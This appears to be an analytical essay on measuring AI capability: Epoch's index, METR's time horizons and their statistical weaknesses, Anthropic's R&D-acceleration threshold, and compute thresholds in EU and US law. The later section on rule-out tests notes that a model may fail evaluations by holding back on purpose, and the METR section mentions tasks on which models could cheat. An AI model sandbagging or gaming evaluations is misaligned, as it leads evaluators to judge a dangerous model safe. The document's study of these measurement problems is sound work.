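The other two measures may have the same weakness. Some mathematics benchmarks belong to both indices, and the tasks that determine a recent model's time horizon are longer and more complex than those that determined an early model's. WeirdML, the one measure without a clear acceleration, used a single benchmark throughout. A shared artefact would produce this pattern, but one benchmark is too little evidence to settle the question.

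Nobody has shown that the change of tests caused the acceleration, and reasoning models brought a real change in training at about the same time. But the evidence for a sudden break is not very strong. The break in the index came about five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The "Rosetta Stone" paper's method estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast, just short of its threshold of a doubling. It also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI warns that its pre-2023 estimates, which help determine the earlier rate, are highly uncertain.

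Evaluators could test for the artefact by refitting the index with only benchmarks older than the models they score. They could also run old and new benchmarks side by side on the same models, as NAEP did with its two reading tests. This is easier with AI than with schoolchildren, because old open-weight models are still available in their original form. If the speed-up remained after these checks, it would be much harder to attribute to the choice of tests.

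### Order and broad trend

The strongest reply to these objections is that the main uses of the index don't depend on exact intervals. Stretching or compressing the scale does not change the order of the models. "Rosetta Stone" also reports that using a different benchmark to fix the zero point and unit changed the estimates very little. The index therefore supports the claims that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 on this kind of test and that the best models have improved greatly since 2023.

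The order is less certain for models with similar scores. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. It gives the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, and they do not include the error there would be if the curve or the assumption of a single dimension were wrong.

Claims about the size of improvements need more than the order of models, so the index does not establish that one new model was twice as large an advance as another, or that general ability has grown almost twice as fast since 2024. The same limit applies to comparisons with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that models overtook experts on technical benchmarks in 2025. That claim is about order, so it would still hold under a different choice of curve. The lab's forecast that models will reach top performers around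 October 2027 depends on extending a straight line, which would bend on another scale that fitted the scores equally well.

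## Measuring AI by human working time

Epoch AI derives the unit of its index from benchmark scores alone. METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, bases its time horizon on how long people take to do the same tasks. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Hours are much easier to interpret than index points. But the scale depends on the accuracy of the human times, and on the assumption that tasks get harder for models at a steady rate as the time people need increases.

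### From human times to a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark all of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires and times professionals with an average of about five years' experience. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

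Each model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and σ is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses. METR finds the constants h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula can also be written as

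odds of success = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

GPT-5 can serve as a worked example. METR's original estimates for it were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The second figure is 0.18 times the first, which requires a β of about 0.815. The curve then gives a prediction for a task of any length:

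| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends partly on which tasks METR uses at each length, and it could change if METR replaced some of them with others that take people just as long.

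### The January 2026 task suite

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat. It then remeasured 14 models. The table gives five of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
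| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Most of the new figures fall within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

The estimates for the old models fell and those for the new models rose, so the revision changed the unit of the scale as well as its zero point. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original suite and 61 times as long on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models behind the estimates largely overlapped. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old figures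 for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better, and it may well be right, but measurements from the two suites are not interchangeable.

### Readings near the end of the scale

METR's estimate of a model's horizon is most reliable when the task suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. No task in the suite took more than 30 hours, so few were longer than the horizons of the best models of early 2026, and small choices in the analysis began to affect the estimates.

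One of these choices was a mistake. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of 25-minute tasks and its curve has to pass through that point. With a slope of 0.815, the curve reaches 50% at 137 minutes, but with a slope of 0.7 it reaches 50% at 181 minutes. For a weak model that solves only 20% of the same tasks, the shallower slope lowers the 50% horizon from 4.6 minutes to 3.5. The penalty therefore exaggerated the difference between weak and strong models. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

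Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve. A METR researcher tested this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Despite improving the model's record, this change lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while almost doubling its 80% horizon to more than 2 hours.

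The researcher also tried other reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The curve that best predicted tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which suggests that METR's data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each one.

A handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR used only the private tasks, the 50% horizon of most models changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from four public machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. These tasks reward step-by-step optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Anthropic told METR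 that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorised these four. METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects how few long tasks its suite contains.

METR's confidence intervals reflect much of this uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. But a scale that cannot measure one model precisely can still show that models are improving fast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and that by early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

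On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing suite.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log t with a function of human time that can rise at varying rates but cannot fall, and estimated its shape from all the models' results together.

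The function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that took people ten times as long were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

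To check that the improvement held beyond the data they had fitted, Nguyen and Fithian grouped similar tasks into 79 families, left out a fifth of the families at a time, and predicted the results on those. Both versions of their model beat the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range that includes the GPT-4 horizons METR revised so sharply in January. Those revisions may have been large partly because, where difficulty hardly changes with task length, a small change in an AI model's success rate produces a large change in its horizon.

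Nguyen and Fithian's other main result supports METR's chart. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's figures therefore seem to track ability on these tasks well, even where the conversion into minutes is wrong. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

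Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, and METR's usual fit would not reveal a new flat or steep stretch because it assumes the line. Extrapolating in time has the same problem. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

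Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's own suite. When METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks, it found only a weak relationship between human time and success. A main author of METR's original paper says that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Price should be a fair proxy for hours of work, and he did not know why there was no correlation. Horizons also vary between fields. They were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

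### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exact, even though it often comes from only a few people or from none. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks have no usable measurement, and the share is much higher among the longest tasks. In the January suite, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The scale was therefore least well calibrated in the range where the newest models were.

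METR found that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to have times that are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, but the method involves extrapolation, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

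ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less robust. If the people METR timed had been systematically faster or slower than typical by the usual spread between individuals, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR leaves failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

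An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not change the doubling time, which depends only on the ratios between horizons. Similarly, the wrong Cepheid zero point did not change the relative distances of galaxies.

This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler still worries that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. This could happen unintentionally, because METR uses only successful attempts and the most skilled people are the most likely to succeed at a hard task. The scale would then depend, unnoticed, on the skill of the people timed.

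Suppose METR timed typical professionals on 10-minute tasks but people twice as fast on 10-hour tasks. Typical professionals would need 20 hours for the longer tasks. If the best model's time horizon rose from 10 minutes to 10 hours in two years, METR would count 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. Measured by typical professionals' times, the horizon would have risen from 10 minutes to 20 hours, which is 6.9 doublings, or one every 3.5 months, so METR would have understated the rate of progress.

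ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. According to METR, the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. This shows that skill varied between kinds of task, but not that it varied with difficulty.

Even so, the long-run trend would probably survive. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so an error that grew to a factor of 2 for the longest tasks would add or remove only one doubling. METR's note on limitations makes this argument and treats the long-run trend, one doubling every six or seven months, as the paper's main result. Claims about recent acceleration are less secure because they use only the upper part of the scale. There are just three doublings between one hour and eight, so one more or fewer would change the rate by a third. Tom Cunningham,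 also at METR, has raised a related concern that if METR consistently misjudged the lengths of the long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

### The November 2026 update

By November 2026, METR had a task suite that could measure more capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that measuring these capabilities has become more difficult. The group added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

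On tasks with a checkable answer, the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. The new doubling time falls between those that the January suite gave for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, about 4.3 and 2.9 months. This is good evidence that the earlier growth was not peculiar to the old tasks. The exact rate is less certain, because any systematic error in the estimated lengths of the new tasks would affect it directly.

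Results were weaker where the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers find it harder to apply reinforcement learning to work of this kind, such as choosing a research direction.

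A program could mark the result of every task used to set the original scale, so the old suite could not show how much it matters whether results can be checked this way. Two kinds of judgment task are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and METR's researchers had to use their own judgment to mark one of them. But the results do show that a horizon of a working week does not apply to all work that takes a person a week. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tests, said he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, and called for much more work of this kind.

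### Human review of the results

People who review a model's work often reject results that an automated check would accept. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models fix bugs in real open-source software, and a fix passes if the software then passes its tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers of such software rejected half of the passing fixes for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

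A rejection rate of that size would drastically reduce a model's time horizon. If reviewers rejected half of a model's successes at every task length, its rate of acceptable work could never rise above 50%, even on tasks where it always passed the tests, so it would have no 50% horizon. The real effect is probably smaller, because maintainers also reject contributions from people, and a rejected change may need only minor repairs. Still, in its own comparison, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of marking it automatically.

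### Agents inside AI companies

OpenAI has measured how well AI agents do its own research work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This broadly matches METR's update.

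The company published more detailed results in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. The kind of work mattered as well as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

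A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about that length. METR's figure for the best models, a working week of about 40 hours, is 10 to 20 times as long. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's agents may not have used the same model and OpenAI's tasks had no uniform human times like METR's. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, which also fits the evidence that models do worse on messy, open-ended work.

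Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger. He found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models in September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend predicts.

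His conclusion that real work is messier than benchmarks agrees with METR's results, but his ratios are less reliable. He did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converting one scale into another near the end of both.

Impossible tasks also strongly affect an 80% horizon, an objection Naam himself lists. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible as written, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but real work includes confused or unachievable requests. Such tasks affect the 50% comparison less, so a gap of 10 to 20 times is the better estimate, though still rough.

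### Whether developers work faster

A time horizon does not indicate how much time a model saves, because a developer who uses the model still has to write instructions, wait, check the output and fix it. In a METR trial, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

The best time horizons were already around an hour at the time, but the two results are compatible. METR calibrated its task lengths on people who were new to each task. It compares them to new employees or freelance contractors, and warns that someone who already knows a project would do equivalent work faster. A task listed as one hour may therefore take experienced developers far less time on a project they know, so the model can save them less time.

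The trial's result also depends on the models of early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, has a horizon of one hour on the January suite, while the best models of November 2026 have horizons of about 40 hours. Assuming that AI still slows developers by 19% would apply an old calibration to new models. In February 2026 METR published an update on AI's effect on developers' productivity, and separately tried to use transcripts of coding agents' work to estimate the time savings. Transcripts are easier to collect than trial results, but they do not show how long the developer would have taken without the agent.

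A more recent METR study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress, Newsroom America reports. Anthropic's engineers work with AI daily and can choose which tasks to give it, so their work could speed up considerably even if agents failed at many tasks when left alone. The published study is heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence, which leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate.

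## Risk thresholds set on earlier models

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so whether the company has crossed it depends partly on METR's estimate of that pace. An error in a scale carries over to any threshold set on it. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for every model above 150 on a capability scale that reads 3 points too low for new models. A model with a true capability of 152 then scores 149 and goes without the safeguards. If the best models gain 15 points a year, as they have on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024, the safeguards arrive about ten weeks late, or ten weeks early if the scale reads 3 points too high.

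If a dangerous model is classified as safe, someone may use it to do serious harm before anyone notices, and a developer cannot recall a model whose parameters other people have already downloaded. Classifying a safe model as dangerous loses the developer time and money and deprives its customers of a useful tool. Repeated false alarms also give the developer a reason to loosen the threshold.

Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that a model with a given reading is dangerous. Leaving the safeguards off costs pM on average, and applying them costs (1 − p)F. If the safeguards work, the developer should apply them when

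p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger, p, passes 1/21, or about 5%. A developer that waits until danger is more likely than not treats the two errors as equally bad. But a hidden bias in the scale makes the developer's estimate of p wrong, however carefully it has weighed the two errors.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

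The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for AI that automates research and development (R&D). Anthropic's concern is that faster AI research could make all the other dangers it lists develop very quickly. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

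- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- It compares that rate with "the rate we'd expect" and also with "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed", each "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, and not to other causes such as more staff or more computation.
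- The trend, if it continues, must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

"Extended" means over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example of doubling, training computation triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, so "effective" computation grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

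If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must have outsiders review its risk report when the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic is also clearly ahead of its competitors, it has promised to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A false alarm could therefore lead to an unnecessary review or delay.

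Anthropic has already changed the wording of this threshold once, in April, and described the change in its log of updates as a minor clarification (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find a way round it. He would rather developers honoured their thresholds even then, because they will be tempted to rationalise when rushing to release a model.

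### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

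The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
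| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The second row shows the results under METR's alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

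METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the apparent speed-up was catching up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so that including their models could distort the comparison. The public evidence does not show which is right.

The choice of models also matters within Anthropic's own data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards. The unreleased models count against that explanation, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also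 fitted well.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. That is a reasonable motive if the information would speed up a race, but the redactions leave AECI, whose unit is uncertain, as the main measurement outsiders can examine.

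### Comparing two slopes

Anthropic's threshold compares two rates of progress, each measured in points gained per year. An error in the zero point does not affect this comparison. If every model's score is 5 points too high, the yearly gains and their ratio stay the same. Multiplying every score by the same factor also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the factor cancels. The ratio becomes wrong when the unit changes partway up the scale, so that a point represents less progress for new models than it did for old ones.

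In this invented example, true ability rises by 10 units in the first year and 14 in the second, so progress is 1.4 times as fast in the second year. On the last scale, each unit of true ability above 110 counts as about 1.43 points.

| | True ability | Reading with a shifted zero point | Reading with a stretched upper part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| After one year | 110 | 115 | 110 |
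| After two years | 124 | 129 | 130 |
| Second gain ÷ first gain | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

On the stretched scale, measured progress reaches Anthropic's threshold while true progress is still well short of it. If the scale were compressed by the same factor instead, a true doubling would be measured as 1.4, so nobody would raise the alarm.

A shift in the zero point cancels only if it affects old and new models alike. Suppose a new training method adds 4 points to the scores of the second year's models without making them more capable. The second gain would then be measured as 18 instead of 14, and the ratio as 1.8 instead of 1.4. Later models trained in the same way would all get the same extra 4 points, so the slope would return to normal. This is why it matters whether the Mythos models brought a jump or a lasting change of rate, and why METR needed several later models to tell.

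AECI's unit could well have changed. METR's alternative assumptions about difficulty in effect space the scale differently, and they moved the ratio from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, a rise from 96% to 98% counts as about nine times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 52%, so a few questions can greatly change a strong model's estimated capability. None of this shows that 1.9 is too high, since the true figure could equally be above 2.

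General capability may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Anthropic's August risk report covered an unreleased model, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on AECI, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. If so, an index of general skills would understate the abilities of models that speed up research.

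### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. By early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public.

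METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) made a slightly stronger judgment. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from METR's public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

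She also argues that the researchers themselves must speed up by much more than a factor of two. In Anthropic's own example, if computation still only triples in a year, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times. That is three years' worth of improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output with no extra computation for experiments takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find.

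Anthropic's staff gave a similar average figure in informal polls in October, saying their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is weak support, since the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and wunan raised this objection to earlier Anthropic figures of this kind in *wunan's Shortform*.

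The policy requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling itself, and the standard of plausibility applies only to its cause. An observed doubling is not established, because the main estimate is 1.9 and reasonable alternatives fall on both sides of 2. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. An expected doubling is easier to defend, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This finding is also relevant to the policy's last condition.

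Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable but not certain. If she has about a 50% chance of being right, the rule for weighing a false alarm against a miss favours treating the threshold as crossed, unless a false alarm would do as much harm to Anthropic and everyone else as a miss. METR's review already provides part of the outside scrutiny that crossing the threshold would require.

### Computation thresholds in law

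Legislators have mostly used a simpler quantity, training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Such a threshold measures danger only if a given amount of training computation keeps producing about the same ability. In late 2023, when European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP, only a few of the most capable models were near it. Developers have since learned to get more ability from the same computation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although estimates vary widely between model families. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 4.6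 × 10²² after three, less than 1% of the threshold. Even if the requirement only halved each year, it would be an eighth of the threshold after three years.

Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the European threshold. The study of changing score boundaries found that the best score expected of a model that size in competition mathematics rose from 3% to 94% within a few years, yet the law treats the earliest and latest of these models alike.

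Efficiency is the hidden property here, and it can cause both kinds of error at once. An efficient new model can have a dangerous ability and fall below the threshold, while an older or less efficient model can be harmless and exceed it. Raising the threshold would exempt more harmless models but miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single threshold removes both errors.

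Computation used to answer queries makes the problem worse, because SB 53 does not count it towards the threshold. The law counts the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But repeated attempts with the finished model can turn a rare success into a likely one, and the developer could not count these in advance because users decide how many to make.

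Regulators still have good reasons to keep these thresholds. The preamble to the AI Act describes computation as a relevant approximation of a model's capabilities at the time the law took effect. It also notes that developers plan their computation in advance, so they can notify the authorities before a model exists, which no benchmark allows. The thresholds don't require prior agreement on a test of danger, and a model cannot lower its computation count by recognising that it is being tested. They also exempt most small companies, which Anthropic's recommendations for regulating the industry also aim to do.

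Both laws also allow corrections. The European Commission can change the EU threshold and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates.

The thresholds work much better for deciding whom to regulate than for measuring danger. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one, so the laws still cover the developers with the largest training runs. Those developers then have to assess their models in other ways. The serious gap is that the developer of an efficient model below the thresholds may have no legal duty to look for dangerous abilities.

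### Tests that no longer rule anything out

For several years, developers who did check for dangerous capabilities could rely on rule-out tests. They gave a model tasks easier than the dangerous act itself, and if it failed, they inferred that it could not do the act. This method does not require an exact measure of the danger. It also avoids much of the problem of choosing units, since a model far below the threshold is below it on any sensible scale.

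The method stops working when models pass the tests. If a model fails all of 20 independent tasks, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below 14%. If it passes 18 of them, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 98%, which rules out almost nothing. The model may still lack the dangerous capability, but the test no longer provides evidence of that.

Frontier models had outgrown many tests by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks, and the uncertainty interval for its time horizon extended to 60 hours or more, so METR's suite could not rule out that the model could do a week's work. The model had also outgrown Anthropic's tests for automated research, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether Claude could fully replace an entry-level colleague working remotely. They said no.

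Harder tests would help, but they take time and money. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of their work, and models may catch up before the test is ready. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had longer tasks, but they reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still becoming harder to measure.

Rule-out tests could give a false sense of safety even before they saturated. Failure on these tests counts as evidence of safety, but a model can fail because evaluators elicited its abilities badly or because it held back on purpose. Underestimating its abilities can lead evaluators to judge a dangerous model safe, which is worse than judging a safe model dangerous.

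### Safety margins and expert judgment

One way to allow for these errors is to leave a safety margin by acting below the dangerous level. The margin has to cover both the likely measurement error and the progress models make before the next test. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with the tests set to trigger somewhat before a model reached the dangerous level.

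Faster progress uses up a margin sooner. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If the pace of progress doubled, to 81-fold a year, it would take about 3.8 months. A developer that kept the same margin would then have half as long to prepare its safeguards, and even less if it learned of the acceleration late.

Choosing the size of the margin requires some idea of how large the hidden bias could be, which data from old models cannot provide. Relevant capabilities might also change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations. A margin wide enough for every possibility would trigger safeguards on nearly every model.

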